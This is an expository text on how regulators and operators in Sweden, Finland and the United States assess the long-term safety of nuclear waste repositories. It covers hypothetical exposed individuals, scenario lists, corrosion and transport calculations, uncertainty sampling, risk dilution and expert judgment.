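The academy's committee thought scientists could extrapolate human activity with reasonable confidence for decades, or at most a few hundred years. They can predict far more about the rock under Yucca Mountain in 200,000 years than about the diet of anyone living there. But a dose limit has to apply to somebody, so regulators define a hypothetical person and assume that person's habits stay fixed.

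The American version is called the reasonably maximally exposed individual. This person lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside the controlled area around the repository, drinks two liters of it a day, and has the average diet and lifestyle of people now living in Amargosa Valley. The department must allow for changes in climate, groundwater and geology, but must assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they were when it applied for a license. This rules out arguments that rely on a future cure for cancer or on people becoming more sensitive to radiation.

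The EPA placed this person about 18 kilometers south of the repository. Water closer to the mountain might be more contaminated, but it lies so deep that people would probably pump only enough for household use. Farther south they could also irrigate crops, and the EPA expected the contaminated food to make their total dose higher.

These choices can loosen a standard even if the dose limit stays the same. Thomas Pigford, a member of the academy's committee, dissented from parts of its 1995 report because he considered the method of estimating exposure unscientific and much less stringent, according to *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain Health* (1995).

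The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2009), which draws on replies from 24 organizations in 13 countries, treats calculated doses as illustrations of what could happen to hypothetical people. The doses are still useful for comparing designs. If the calculated dose to a hypothetical villager is 0.01 millisieverts with one design and 0.1 with another, the first design keeps the waste away from people better, whoever ends up living there.

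The safety claim does not cover everyone. Swedish operators have to calculate the consequences for people nearby if someone drills into the repository without knowing what it holds, but they do not have to report the direct consequences for the drillers.

### Whether later generations may get less protection

The Yucca Mountain rule allows a person living 10,001 years after closure to receive almost seven times the dose allowed two years earlier, though a given dose would do the same harm at either time. Using the Swedish conversion factor, the later limit of 1 millisievert a year corresponds to a risk of harm of about 1 in 14,000 a year, or about half a percent over 70 years.

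The EPA defended the higher limit mainly by arguing that nobody can be as confident in a dose projected over a million years as in one projected over 10,000, so applying the same limit to both would not be a reasonable test. But uncertainty about a dose is a reason to trust the calculation less, and engineers normally respond to uncertainty by adding a safety margin. It does not follow that people should be allowed a higher dose.

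A different defense compares repositories with other kinds of waste. Peterson, Kastenberg and Corradini (2004), in *Going Beyond 10,000 Years at Yucca Mountain*, pointed out that American rules protect the distant future far less from toxic chemicals, some of which never decay. A typical permit for a hazardous-waste landfill lasted 30 years. They cited an analysis of a hypothetical landfill containing arsenic, chromium and other metals. In that analysis, people farming the site a thousand years later, after society had forgotten the landfill, would have an estimated 30 percent lifetime chance of cancer.

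Peterson and colleagues concluded that Yucca Mountain should meet a standard that the country could reasonably apply to all long-lived waste, and that average doses below natural background should not count as substantive harm. They are right that the rules for different wastes are inconsistent, but this supports stricter rules for arsenic at least as well as looser ones for plutonium. They also argued that abandoning the project would use up money that could probably do more for human welfare elsewhere. That argument is harder to dismiss, because the interests of people alive today count too.

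Under Finnish law, disposed waste may not cause exposure above the level that people consider acceptable at the time of disposal. Sweden keeps its risk limit unchanged and relaxes only how its regulator interprets the evidence. This seems a better response to uncertainty than raising the limit, because it does not imply that later people matter less. But beyond 100,000 years no calculated result clearly fails, which gives a regulator who wants to approve a repository wide discretion. The American limit is looser, but a calculated mean dose of 1.1 millisieverts would exceed it. In 2009, the Nuclear Energy Agency reported that many national programs were still discussing how to balance competing ethical principles.

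### Choices that any long-horizon claim must make

A long-horizon safety claim requires choosing which harm to measure, whom to protect, what period to cover, what probability of harm to tolerate, and when to switch from calculation to qualitative argument. A lax choice about one can undo a strict choice about another. For example, a limit of 14 microsieverts would mean very little if it applied to the average dose across Sweden, because most people there will never drink water from near Forsmark.

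Repository regulators can make these choices fairly precisely because they have a common unit of harm, the sievert. It lets them add up the effects of different kinds of radioactive atom, whether people drink or eat them, and convert the total into a risk of cancer. Regulators also set the terms independently of the operator. An operator that expected its canisters to start failing after 12,000 years would have a reason to prefer a 10,000-year period.

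Regulators differ most over when to stop relying on numbers. Sweden stops requiring strict comparison with its limit after about 100,000 years. In Finland, STUK expects other evidence, such as natural analogues and the geological history of the site, to matter more as the period gets longer. Beyond a million years, it expects this evidence to be the main basis for the argument. At Yucca Mountain, the dose limit applies in full for a million years, and the rule sets no limit after that.

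## Listing what could happen to the system

To show that a repository meets a dose or risk limit, the operator has to decide which futures to test against it. The rock, water, clay and metal could develop in more ways over a million years than anyone could calculate, so engineers pick a small number of scenarios, each describing one course of development, and argue that together these cover everything that matters for safety. If they overlook a process at this stage, the later calculations will omit it too, however carefully they are done.

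SKB's 2011 assessment for Forsmark, known as SR-Site, shows how this works in practice.

### Collecting features, events and processes

The safety assessment starts with a list of features, events and processes, or FEPs, that could affect how the repository develops. A fracture in the rock is a feature, an earthquake is an event and corrosion is a process. SKB had lists from its earlier assessments. *FEP report for the safety assessment SR-Site* (2010) describes how SKB checked them against an international database run by the Nuclear Energy Agency. The database combined the lists of ten repository projects and held 1,671 entries.

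Kristina Skagius, a consultant, went through the entries one by one. She could drop an entry if it did not fit the Swedish waste, design or geology, or if other entries already covered it. SKB dropped 370 entries, including those on volcanoes and on waste melted into glass. Doubtful entries stayed in, and specialists in fuel, clay or rock later decided what to do with them.

SKB sorted most of the remaining FEPs into those that describe the repository's starting state, those that act inside it, and those that act on it from outside, such as climate. Each part of the repository has about 20 internal processes. For each process, the specialists recorded what it depends on, what experiments have found, and when it matters. They then decided whether to model it, neglect it, or neglect it only while some condition holds. For example, SKB neglects a form of copper corrosion that involves chloride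 as long as the groundwater is not very acidic and contains less than 2 moles of chloride per liter.

The starting state is the rock before excavation, plus the canisters and clay just after workers put them in place. SKB concluded from its tests of the sealing method that all 6,000 canisters would be tight at that point. The list has separate entries for departures from the plan, such as sabotage, an undetected mishap or a repository abandoned unsealed.

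### Safety functions and their limits

To identify which of the listed processes threaten safety, SKB divided containment into smaller safety functions for the canister, clay and rock. It gave each function an indicator, a property that can be measured or calculated, and set a numerical limit on it where it could. For some functions, it could only say that the indicator should be "high" or "low". The table lists some of the functions with numerical limits.

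| Part | Safety function | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Canister | Keep out corrosion | Copper thickness above zero |
| Canister | Withstand pressure from all sides | Pressure below 45 megapascals |
| Clay | Stop water flowing to the canister | Water conductivity below 10^−12 meters per second, swelling pressure above 1 megapascal |
| Clay | Cushion the canister when rock slips | Density below 2,050 kilograms per cubic meter |
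| Clay | Avoid turning into another mineral | Temperature below 100 °C |
| Rock | Stay mechanically stable | Slip across a canister hole below 5 centimeters |

These limits differ from design specifications, which apply only at the start. The copper shell must be 5 centimeters thick when it goes into the ground, but it protects against corrosion as long as any of that thickness remains. Crossing a limit does not necessarily mean a leak. For example, the copper may last for hundreds of thousands of years after water starts flowing through the clay.

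If there is too little clay in the hole, its density is too low and it swells too weakly to close the gaps around the canister. If there is too much, the clay becomes stiff and transmits a sudden slip in the rock to the canister. SKB therefore set an upper limit on density, and it uses the limits for conductivity and swelling pressure to rule out a density that is too low.

### One possible future, through eight ice ages

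SKB next works through one plausible future in detail, which it calls the reference evolution. It assumes that the last glacial cycle, which took about 120,000 years, repeats eight times to fill the million years. In a second version, greenhouse gases keep the climate warm for longer at the start. SKB uses both versions to show how the parts of the repository affect one another and where the safety functions come under strain, not to forecast the future.

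In the reference evolution, heat from the fuel brings the canister and clay to their peak temperatures within a few decades. The rock then takes tens of thousands of years to cool back to its natural 11 °C. Water takes a few decades to soak into the clay in some holes and several thousand years in others. Microbes and minerals use up the oxygen trapped during construction. Much later, the ground freezes from the surface down, though never as far as the canisters, and ice sheets advance over the site. Their weight can raise the groundwater pressure at repository depth from about 5 megapascals to as much as 26. Even with the pressure of the swollen clay added, the total stays below the 45 megapascals that the canister must withstand.

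SKB checked every safety function at each stage and found that nearly all held for most of the 6,000 canisters throughout. The main exception is erosion of the clay. Clay particles stick together in moderately salty water, but in very fresh water, such as meltwater from an ice sheet, they can separate and drift away through fractures in the rock. Almost 5,000 of the canister positions have no water-carrying fracture, so little clay can erode there. At the few positions with the fastest flow, enough clay may erode for water to start flowing past the canister. SKB calculated that this would happen at 23 positions within a million years, but acknowledged that scientists understand the erosion process poorly.

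### Working backward from failure

The reference evolution covers only two versions of the climate and a repository built to plan. To find other futures that matter, SKB started with failure and asked, "What characterises a failed repository?" A canister can fail because it corrodes through, because pressure crushes it or because slipping rock shears it. The clay can freeze, turn into another mineral or let water flow through it. Each of these six failures became a scenario, however unlikely it seemed, and the analysts looked for every way it could happen.

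Most of the ways that water could come to flow through the clay involve the clay losing density. Workers might put too little clay in the hole. Inflowing water might cut a channel through the clay before it has swollen and wash some of it out. The clay might also swell upwards into the tunnel if the material there is too loose. SKB found that none of these would do enough damage to let water flow through. The channel, for instance, would remove at most 41 kilograms of clay from a hole, or about 26 liters. The remaining possibility was erosion by fresh water, which might last longer than in the reference evolution.

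To test this, SKB used harsher versions of the climate. One greatly extends the present warm period, so that rain supplies fresh groundwater for longer, and another keeps the ice sheet in place for an unusually long time, so that meltwater does. SKB used six climate cases in all, including one with the deepest frozen ground, to test whether the clay could freeze, and one with the thickest ice, to test whether pressure could crush a canister.

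Because the erosion process is so uncertain, SKB also considered two extremes, one in which no clay erodes anywhere and one in which water flows past every canister from the first day. The second is only slightly worse than the reference evolution. In one groundwater model, the average number of canisters that corrode through within a million years rises from 0.12 to 0.17. In holes where water flows fast enough to threaten the copper, it takes much less time to remove the clay than to corrode through the metal, so the canisters fail only a little sooner if the clay is missing from the start. In the other holes, the flow is too slow to corrode a canister through in a million years even without the clay. The analysts could therefore bound the number of failed canisters without settling how clay erodes, although they did need to be right about how copper corrodes.

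SKB then used the resulting state of the clay as an input to the canister scenarios. It also asked whether separate problems could occur together, such as an earthquake while a thick ice sheet is already pressing on the canister. Only one further combination needed its own calculation, in which slipping rock breaks a canister and the clay around it then erodes.

### Main, less probable and "what if" scenarios

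Swedish regulations classify scenarios by their role in the safety argument. The main scenario follows the probable course of events and, in SR-Site, is based on the reference evolution. Less probable scenarios cover departures from the main scenario that the operator cannot rule out, and the operator adds their risk to the total. The operator studies residual scenarios regardless of their probability and excludes their risk from the total.

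SKB classed a scenario as residual if it was not physically reasonable under cautious assumptions, and set no numerical probability cutoff. Freezing of the clay, its transformation into another mineral and crushing of the canister all became residual, while corrosion and shearing of the canister stayed in the risk total. For scenarios in the risk total, SKB normally assumes that the scenario will occur, and allows only for the probability of particular events within it, such as a large earthquake. This avoids having to defend a probability that nobody can estimate well, and any error is likely to overstate the repository's risk.

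The "what if" cases are also residual scenarios. In these, SKB removed a barrier without explaining why it would fail. It supposed, for example, that all 6,000 canisters had a large hole on the day of burial, that every deposition hole had lost enough clay for water to flow through, or both. It ran five such cases, then repeated each one without the rock's ability to hold back radioactive material. Comparing the doses shows how much each barrier contributes. Even the harshest cases leave some protection in place, because they assume that the tunnels are properly filled and that the groundwater moves slowly and keeps its favorable chemistry.

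### Finnish and American approaches

Posiva, which plans to bury the same kind of canister in similar rock, also defines scenarios by how well the barriers perform. The Finnish regulator's guide calls for a base scenario in which every safety function meets its target, variant scenarios in which one or more functions are weakened, and disturbance scenarios for unlikely events such as a large earthquake. Posiva organized its license applications this way.

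American practice starts with the full list of FEPs and gives a reason for keeping or dropping each one. At Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy could drop events below the threshold of 1 in 100 million per year. It could also drop a more likely FEP if leaving it out would not significantly change the results. It then grouped the remaining FEPs into scenario classes covering normal aging, canisters with early defects, earthquakes and volcanic activity. Sweden could rule out volcanoes at the outset, but Yucca Mountain has small extinct ones nearby. The department put the chance of molten rock reaching the repository at about 1.7 in 100 million per year, just above the threshold, so it had to keep volcanic activity in the analysis.

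An outsider can check exclusions more easily against a numerical threshold than against a test of whether something is "physically reasonable". But the result can depend on how the analyst divides up the events. An event with a chance of 5 in 100 million per year is above the threshold and stays on the list. If the analyst splits it into ten equally likely versions, each has a chance of 0.5 in 100 million per year, and all ten drop out. Reviewers therefore have to check that the entries on the list are broad enough. This problem is smaller when the analyst works backward from a failed canister, because that requires considering every way of breaking the canister together.

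### People who drill into the repository

Human intrusion means that people in the future break into the repository, usually by drilling, without knowing what it holds. Whether anyone drills at Forsmark in 5,000 years depends on what people want by then, what tools they have and what they remember. In 1992, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences whether scientists could predict the probability of intrusion at Yucca Mountain over 10,000 years. The academy's committee answered that they could not. It advised regulators to assume that an intrusion happens and assess how well the repository would withstand it.

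Regulators therefore prescribe a stylized case, a simple scenario that everyone agrees to analyze. In the Yucca Mountain case, a crew looking for water drills a single hole with present-day equipment. The hole passes through a waste package too decayed for the drillers to notice and continues down to the groundwater. The Department of Energy must calculate the dose from any material that escapes down the hole. Without such a rule, the department and its opponents could argue indefinitely about how people will drill in the future. The drawback is that the calculation does not estimate how likely an intrusion is.

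Sweden asks for a case of direct drilling and some examples of less direct disturbance, all based on present-day habits and technology. SKB analyzed a crew that drills into a canister and brings pieces of fuel to the surface, a tunnel built in the rock above the repository, a mine nearby, and a repository abandoned before it is sealed. It considered only unintentional acts and left all of these cases out of the total risk, as the regulator's guidance directs. SKB calculated the drillers' exposure even though the guidance excuses operators from reporting the direct consequences for them. It also pointed out that this exemption conflicts with another regulation, which calls for scenarios that illustrate harm to intruders.

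At WIPP, drilling counts towards the release limits. The plant lies in the Delaware Basin, where companies drill for oil and gas, so nobody could treat a borehole there as far-fetched. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule tells the Department of Energy to count the deep holes drilled in the basin over the previous 100 years and to assume that drilling continues at the same average rate for 10,000 years. In its 1996 application, the department arrived at 46.8 holes per square kilometer over the whole period. If the waste covers a tenth of a square kilometer, the average number of holes that hit it is about 4.7. For holes drilled at random, the chance that none hits it is

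e^(−4.68) ≈ 0.009

or a little under 1 percent.

The assumed drilling rate is a convention rather than a forecast. The oil industry has existed for less than two centuries, and the oil under New Mexico will not last another hundred centuries. The rate also depends on the drilling record, so later applications had to use higher rates because companies had drilled many more wells in the meantime. Still, the rule makes the department design for intrusion at a site where intrusion is plausible, and it prevents the department from assuming that future people will be careful.

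### Whether anyone can show that the list is complete

The first evidence that SKB missed nothing important comes from other countries' lists. Two more projects added 253 entries to the international database between two of its versions. SKB compared these entries with its own list and added no processes for the fuel, canister, clay or rock as a result. This suggests that few processes are left to find, at least with the methods in use.

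Working backward from canister failure also supports the list, because any process that attacks a canister has to corrode the metal, crush it or shear it. An overlooked process would therefore still belong to a scenario that the analysts have examined. After finishing the calculations, SKB also checked that the FEPs it had left out were still negligible given the results.

The Swedish regulator also commissioned an outside review. Hicks and Baldwin's *Review of FEP Handling in the SR-Site Safety Assessment* (2012) concluded that the work builds confidence that SKB considered the broad range of relevant factors. The reviewers thought it unlikely that newer studies had identified many new FEPs. But they found that nine of the ten lists in the comparison dated from the 1990s or earlier, and they named more recent lists from Japan, Switzerland, Finland and elsewhere that they thought SKB should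 at least have known about. They also found no sign that anyone had checked some of the records.

Hicks and Baldwin also looked closely at a few FEPs, including a nuclear chain reaction, which could in principle start if enough uranium or plutonium gathered in one place. SKB's list had an entry for a chain reaction inside a canister but none for one outside it, and the only explanation in the database was that this "can be excluded". The supporting reports cited work on Yucca Mountain, where the conditions are very different. Yet the international database did not include the Yucca Mountain list, and SKB had judged that this gap did not matter because the design there is so different. The reviewers did not conclude that such a chain reaction was likely, but they asked for arguments that apply to the Swedish design.

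The ten lists are also less independent than their number suggests. Three came from Swedish projects, and all ten drew on a fairly small profession whose members read one another's reports. Since the comparison, SKB has produced a later version of the assessment, which includes *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022), and NEA has added the *SKB PSAR SFK List* and a newer international list to its online database.

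A deeper objection is that comparing lists can only reveal what somebody already knows. If no scientist has noticed a process, it will be missing from all ten lists, and outside reviewers will not notice the omission. Working backward does not solve this, because it shows that an unknown process would have to corrode, crush or shear the canister, but not how fast it would do so. For example, SKB's scheme had a place under corrosion for the suggestion that copper might corrode in pure, oxygen-free water, but the idea came from laboratory work, and reasoning about failed canisters would not have produced it. SKB judged the evidence weak and calculated that the effect would be negligible even if the mechanism were real.

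The "what if" cases are a better answer to unknown processes, because they do not depend on knowing why a barrier failed. If the doses stay tolerable with a hole in every canister, it matters less what made the holes. But an unknown process might damage several barriers together, as can both failures that SKB could not rule out. In one, water flowing fast through a fracture erodes the clay, speeds up corrosion of the copper and then quickly carries away the escaping material. In the other, slipping rock can damage more than the canister.

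SKB did not claim to have proved that its list was complete. It called the selection of scenarios subjective and said it would be difficult to find a method that guaranteed every detail was right. It also acknowledged a risk of bias because many of the judgments came from a core team that had worked on the KBS-3 design for years. The evidence suggests that SKB is unlikely to have overlooked a process that specialists already knew to be important, but it is much weaker evidence against the existence of an important process that none of them had discovered.

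### Conditions the list relies on

This method works as well as it does partly because the system has a boundary. SKB could define the system as the fuel, the engineered barriers, the surrounding rock and the local environment. Outside influences could affect it in only a few ways, mainly through climate, large-scale geology and people. After closure, nobody adds new parts to the repository or connects it to anything else.

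The listing is also easier because a repository has few barriers. If a canister can fail in three ways and the clay can be in four states, including intact, there are twelve combinations, which a team can examine one at a time. A system with twenty parts, each either working or failed, would have more than a million combinations.

Finally, the processes do not respond to the analysis. Publishing a list of the ways copper can corrode does not change how fast it corrodes, and a large fracture stays where it is when SKB rejects a canister position because of it. People are the exception, since they can read the records, forget them or look for the copper. Regulators deal with this by prescribing what the people in the scenario do.

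## Calculating releases over ten thousand to a million years

Once an operator has chosen its scenarios, it has to calculate how much radiation would reach people in each one, which engineers call a performance assessment. The calculation follows the waste through a chain of steps: a barrier fails, water dissolves some of the fuel, the dissolved atoms travel through clay and rock, and a few of them reach someone's well or field. The result of each step is an input to the next. Many other inputs are uncertain, so analysts run the whole chain hundreds or thousands of times with different values to see how much the results vary.

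### How long copper lasts

Anyone can do a simple version of the first step by hand. The copper shell around a KBS-3 canister is about 50 millimeters thick. If corrosion removes 10 nanometers a year, the shell lasts

50 mm ÷ 10 nm per year = 5 million years

and no canister corrodes through within the million years that SKB assessed. At half a micrometer a year, the shell lasts only 100,000 years and every canister fails. After ten years in a laboratory, the copper would have lost a tenth of a micrometer in the first case and 5 micrometers in the second. Both losses are much smaller than the width of a human hair.

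SKB therefore needed to know what controls the rate. In groundwater without oxygen, the main threat to copper is dissolved sulfide, and each sulfide ion can use up two copper atoms. Corrosion can then go no faster than the water delivers sulfide. Suppose 10 liters of water a year flow past a patch of copper measuring 1,000 square centimeters, and each liter carries 10^−5 moles of sulfide. A mole of copper takes up 7.1 cubic centimeters, so the yearly loss is at most

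10 × 10^−5 × 2 × 7.1 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−6 centimeters

or 14 nanometers, and the shell lasts about 3.5 million years. With ten times the flow, it lasts 350,000 years. This turns a question about metal into one about water, which geologists can investigate by drilling holes at the site. It works only if nothing else attacks the copper at a comparable rate, which critics of SKB disputed.

Early corrosion rates can also be a poor guide to later ones. SKB estimated that corrosion would remove less than 1 millimeter of copper during operation and the first thousand years after closure. Much of that corrosion comes from oxygen trapped during construction and sulfide already present in the clay, and both will run out. Assuming a steady millimeter per thousand years, which would consume the shell in about 50,000 years, would therefore overstate later corrosion.

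### From the fuel to the surface

When water gets into a failed canister, a small part of the radioactive material dissolves almost at once. The rest comes out only as the ceramic fuel dissolves, which takes 10 million years if one ten-millionth of the fuel dissolves each year. The fuel also sits in metal tubes, which available data suggest would last at least 100,000 years. SKB left the tubes' protection out of its calculation because local corrosion or cracking might open them sooner.

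Hardly any water flows through intact clay, so dissolved atoms have to cross it by diffusion, the random motion that spreads ink through still water. This takes roughly L²/D, where L is the thickness of the clay and D measures how fast the atoms spread. For 35 centimeters of clay and a D of 10^−10 square meters per second, the crossing takes about 40 years. Some elements stick to the clay and spread far more slowly. An element with a D of 10^−14 takes about 400,000 years.

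Sticking matters in the rock too. In the simplest model, an element moves more slowly than the water by a factor of

R = 1 + (ρ/θ) × K

where ρ is the density of the rock, θ is the fraction of it that consists of pores, and K describes how strongly the element sticks. With ρ at 2 kilograms per liter, θ at 0.2 and K at 10 liters per kilogram, R is 101. If the water takes 1,000 years to reach the surface, the element takes about 100,000. Only around 5 percent of any plutonium-239 would survive that journey. Iodine-129 hardly sticks at all and has a half-life of about 16 million years, so nearly all of it would arrive.

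The last step converts a release into a dose. SKB assumed that the whole release reaches the surface at the spot that gives the highest dose, and that people always live and farm there. It also assumed a mild climate throughout, although ice or sea will cover Forsmark for long periods when nobody will live there.

The chain at Yucca Mountain has the same form but different steps. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety report in its 2008 license application, starts with rain and snow on the ridge and calculates how much water soaks in and drips into the tunnels. It then models the corrosion of the titanium shields and the waste packages, and the movement of dissolved waste down to the water table and 18 kilometers south to a well. The department could not model every package separately, so it sorted them into 20 groups by type of waste, amount of water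 in the surrounding rock and whether water drips onto them.

### Sampling the uncertain inputs

Uncertainty about the inputs comes in two kinds. The date of the next large earthquake is a matter of chance. The stress at which the nickel alloy begins to crack is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly. Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry, in *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, describe how the department kept the two apart. For one set of values for the poorly known numbers, the analysts averaged the dose over all the earthquakes, eruptions and manufacturing defects that chance might produce. They repeated this for 300 sets of values. The mean dose at time t is then

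(D₁(t) + D₂(t) + … + D₃₀₀(t)) ÷ 300

where each D is the average over chance events for one set. The spread among the 300 curves comes from lack of knowledge, which further research could reduce. Research does nothing about the chance events themselves.

The analysts used only 300 sets of values for the assessment's 392 poorly known inputs. They chose the values by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input into 300 equally likely slices, draws one value from each slice and combines the values of different inputs at random, so that every part of each input's range is sampled. Hansen, Brooks and colleagues report in *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment* that three independent samples of 300 gave similar results. This agreement shows that 300 sets were enough for these models and ranges, but it isn't evidence that the models or ranges are right, since all three samples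 used the same ones.

The department calculated a dose for each kind of event separately and added the doses together, assuming that the events do not make one another's effects much worse. But for the million-year period it calculated the effects of corrosion and earthquakes together, because corrosion thins the packages and makes them easier for an earthquake to damage.

### Results for Forsmark

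Under SKB's assumptions, the most likely number of failed canisters at Forsmark after a million years is zero. The chance of a corrosion failure depends heavily on the groundwater model, particularly on whether larger fractures also let water through more easily. SKB ran three versions of that relationship, each once with the clay eroding gradually and once with water flowing past the canisters from the start. In the harshest combination, the first canister fails after 48,000 years. The chance of a corrosion failure is 4.3 percent in the first 100,000 years and between 6 and 12 percent in each later 100,000-year period.

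Kautsky and colleagues give the highest mean dose from corrosion as 0.18 to 0.96 microsieverts a year across the six cases. The Swedish risk limit corresponds to about 14 microsieverts a year, roughly fifteen times the dose in the worst case. The doses vary about fivefold because they depend on a groundwater relationship that SKB could not determine with confidence.

Earthquakes contribute less. SKB put the chance that slipping rock breaks a canister at 7.9 percent over the million years, and at 2.4 in 100,000 over the first thousand years. At that lower probability, about 40,000 such repositories would have one early failure on average. For these cases, SKB assumed that the rock retains none of the radionuclides that escape.

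The total risk stays below the limit for the whole million years, but it is still rising at the end because more barriers fail over time. SKB's "what if" case, which assumes no working canisters, no clay and no retention in the rock, gives an idea of how far it could rise. In that case, the risk at a million years was comparable to that from natural background radiation. SKB considered that the real risk could lie anywhere between its calculated curve and zero.

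### Results for Yucca Mountain

In the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Safety of a Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2008), the highest mean dose calculated for the first 10,000 years was 0.0024 millisieverts a year, about a sixtieth of the limit. For the rest of the million years, the department reported the median dose because the proposed rule still used it. The highest median was 0.0096 millisieverts a year, and 5 percent of the results for that period were above 0.091.

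The final rule, issued a few months later, used the mean and a limit of 1 millisievert. The department's results also met this limit, since the highest dose in any of its calculations was about 0.4 millisieverts.

Earthquake shaking produced most of the calculated dose, followed by molten rock entering the tunnels. The department assumed that molten rock reaching any tunnel would destroy every package in the repository, which is clearly pessimistic. Its treatment of the titanium shields is less clearly pessimistic. The shields last about 300,000 years on average in the department's model, but no one has observed titanium in such a tunnel for even a thousandth of that time.

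In 2014 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found, with reasonable expectation, that the Yucca Mountain application met the requirements for the period after closure (Dillon, 2014, *Yucca Mountain Design Meets NRC Regulatory Requirements, SER Volume Three Says*). The commission itself has never ruled on the license.

### Results for WIPP

WIPP's main limits apply to the probability of large releases, so the department reports its results as curves rather than doses. It calls a release equal to the combined limit one "EPA unit", as the EPA (1998) explained in its first review. The department simulates thousands of possible futures, and in most of them drillers hit the waste. Material can escape as drill cuttings, as waste that crumbles into the hole, as brine that spurts to the surface, or slowly through groundwater.

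The analysts draw a curve by counting how many futures exceed each size of release. If 300 out of 10,000 exceed 1 unit, the curve is at 3 percent for 1 unit, well under the permitted 10 percent. Fewer than ten of the 10,000 futures may exceed 10 units. With only 1,000 futures, a single one above 10 units would break that limit.

According to the EPA (2010), the department drew 300 such curves for an earlier renewal of WIPP's certification, each based on 10,000 futures and a different set of uncertain inputs. The mean curve matters most for compliance. In August 2025, when the department wanted to add new areas for waste, the EPA (2025) had concerns about several of its inputs, so it changed them and ran its own analysis of a 12-panel repository. The mean releases stayed below the limits. This is better evidence than a rerun by the department because the EPA chose the changes, but the analysis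 still used the same general model of how waste escapes.

### When averaging hides harm

Averaging over possible futures can hide a high dose to a few people. It can also make a repository look safer the less anyone knows about it. Suppose a release is certain to happen once and gives people nearby 1 millisievert a year for 1,000 years. If it could start at any time within 100,000 years, the average dose is 0.01 millisieverts a year, which is a hundredth of what those people receive and low enough to meet the Swedish limit.

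Now suppose that scientists become less sure about the date, so that the release could come at any time within a million years. The harm from the release is the same, but the average falls to 0.001 because the date is less certain. Specialists call this apparent improvement risk dilution.

One way to detect whether averaging has understated peak doses is to compare two calculations. The ordinary method averages the dose across simulations for each year, then takes the highest yearly average. The alternative takes the highest dose in each simulation, whenever it occurs, and averages those. If the peaks come at different times, the ordinary method gives a lower result.

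In SKB's central corrosion case, the two methods gave 0.177 and 0.179 microsieverts a year. The results are close because the dose keeps rising after a canister fails, so nearly every simulation peaks at the end of the million years. For earthquakes, the figures were 0.15 and 0.28, so averaging understated the typical peak by almost half, though both figures are far below the limit.

The material that dissolves at once was harder to deal with because it produces a short pulse of radiation. Averaged in the ordinary way, the risk from these pulses was never above 4.7 × 10^−10 a year. SKB then followed a method in the regulator's guidance, which multiplies the dose from a pulse by the chance that a canister has failed at any time up to then. In the harshest corrosion case, the failure probabilities for the ten spans of 100,000 years add up to about 0.87, and a pulse at the end gives 4.3 microsieverts.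 The result is

0.87 × 4.3 × 10^−6 × 0.073 ≈ 2.7 × 10^−7

which is nearly 600 times higher than the ordinary average but still about a quarter of the limit. SKB pointed out that this figure is not a true annual risk. Its purpose is to check that the repository does not pass merely because nobody knows when a canister will fail.

The American test offers less protection against this problem. An intrusion of molten rock at Yucca Mountain has a chance of about 1.7 in 100 million per year. If it gave people 10 millisieverts a year for 1,000 years, it would add less than 0.0002 millisieverts to the mean annual dose. To see what would happen to those people, a reader has to look at the results for that event separately.

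### Experts as a source of inputs

Some inputs come from expert judgment because there is too little data to calculate them. Helton and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for Yucca Mountain describe predictive models supported by limited data, and allow expert judgment to supplement that data.

In a formal expert elicitation, organizers give specialists the same data and ask each one for a range of values with probabilities. The specialists explain their reasoning, question one another and may revise their answers. The organizers then combine the answers, often by giving each person equal weight. Unlike an analyst's private guess, this method leaves a record that outsiders can criticize.

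The department convened such a panel in 1995 to estimate how often molten rock would reach the repository. The panel had to infer the rate from the few small volcanoes nearby. The resulting distribution ran from zero to 7.8 in 10 million per year, with the upper end about 45 times the mean. Hansen and colleagues found that this rate was among the three inputs that most influenced the million-year dose. The dose, a central result of the assessment, therefore depends on how a small group of specialists interpreted sparse evidence.

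The results also depend on how analysts combine expert opinions. If three experts put the annual chance of an event at 1, 2 and 30 in 100 million, the median is 2 but the mean is 11, mostly because of one expert. Earthquake experts' estimates for Yucca Mountain were skewed in a similar way, with the mean typically above 80 percent of the individual estimates. The department used only the mean, which is a cautious choice. But Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis includes no uncertainty about how often earthquakes of a given size occur, so the spread of results leaves out the experts' disagreement about the event that contributes most to the dose.

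### Chlorine-36 at Yucca Mountain

Measurements can also undermine an assumption that seemed safe. Early assessments of Yucca Mountain assumed that very little water moved down through the rock, mostly through tiny pores and over thousands of years. In the mid-1990s, scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory, led by June Fabryka-Martin, tested this assumption by looking for chlorine-36 in samples from a new exploratory tunnel.

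Chlorine-36 is a rare radioactive form of chlorine. American nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s made large amounts of it from the salt in seawater, and rain carried it down all over the world. The scientists washed the salt out of crushed rock and measured how much of its chlorine was chlorine-36. They treated anything above about 1,250 chlorine-36 atoms per 10^15 chlorine atoms as a sign of the bomb tests. Most samples were below that level, but some, mainly near faults, were well above it, which implied that a little water had traveled 200 to 300 meters down in less than 50 years.

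In response, the department asked the US Geological Survey to organize an independent check. Workers drilled about 50 new holes across two of the zones where the high values had appeared. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analyzed samples from these holes and found no sign of bomb-test chlorine. Los Alamos analyzed other samples and again found some. The laboratories had prepared their rock differently, and harder crushing can release old chlorine that hides the newer kind, but this did not fully explain the conflicting results. The final report in 2006 did not resolve the disagreement.

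The consequences for safety were smaller than the headlines suggested. A fast path can carry very little water, and the dose depends mainly on how much water reaches the waste. The department's later models included both quick flow through fractures and slow flow through pores, so they no longer needed the original assumption. The episode is still awkward for the method, because competent people had built slow flow into the assessment, and only a measurement that the assessment did not require showed that they might be wrong. Even after that measurement, two national laboratories could not agree on what was in the rock.

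### Whether anyone can validate such a model

Around the same time, several scientists disputed that these models could be validated at all. In *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992), the hydrologists Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft argued that a groundwater model is a scientific hypothesis, so tests can refute it but never prove it. Modelers usually adjust a model until it reproduces past water levels, but many different settings can reproduce those levels equally well and still give different forecasts.

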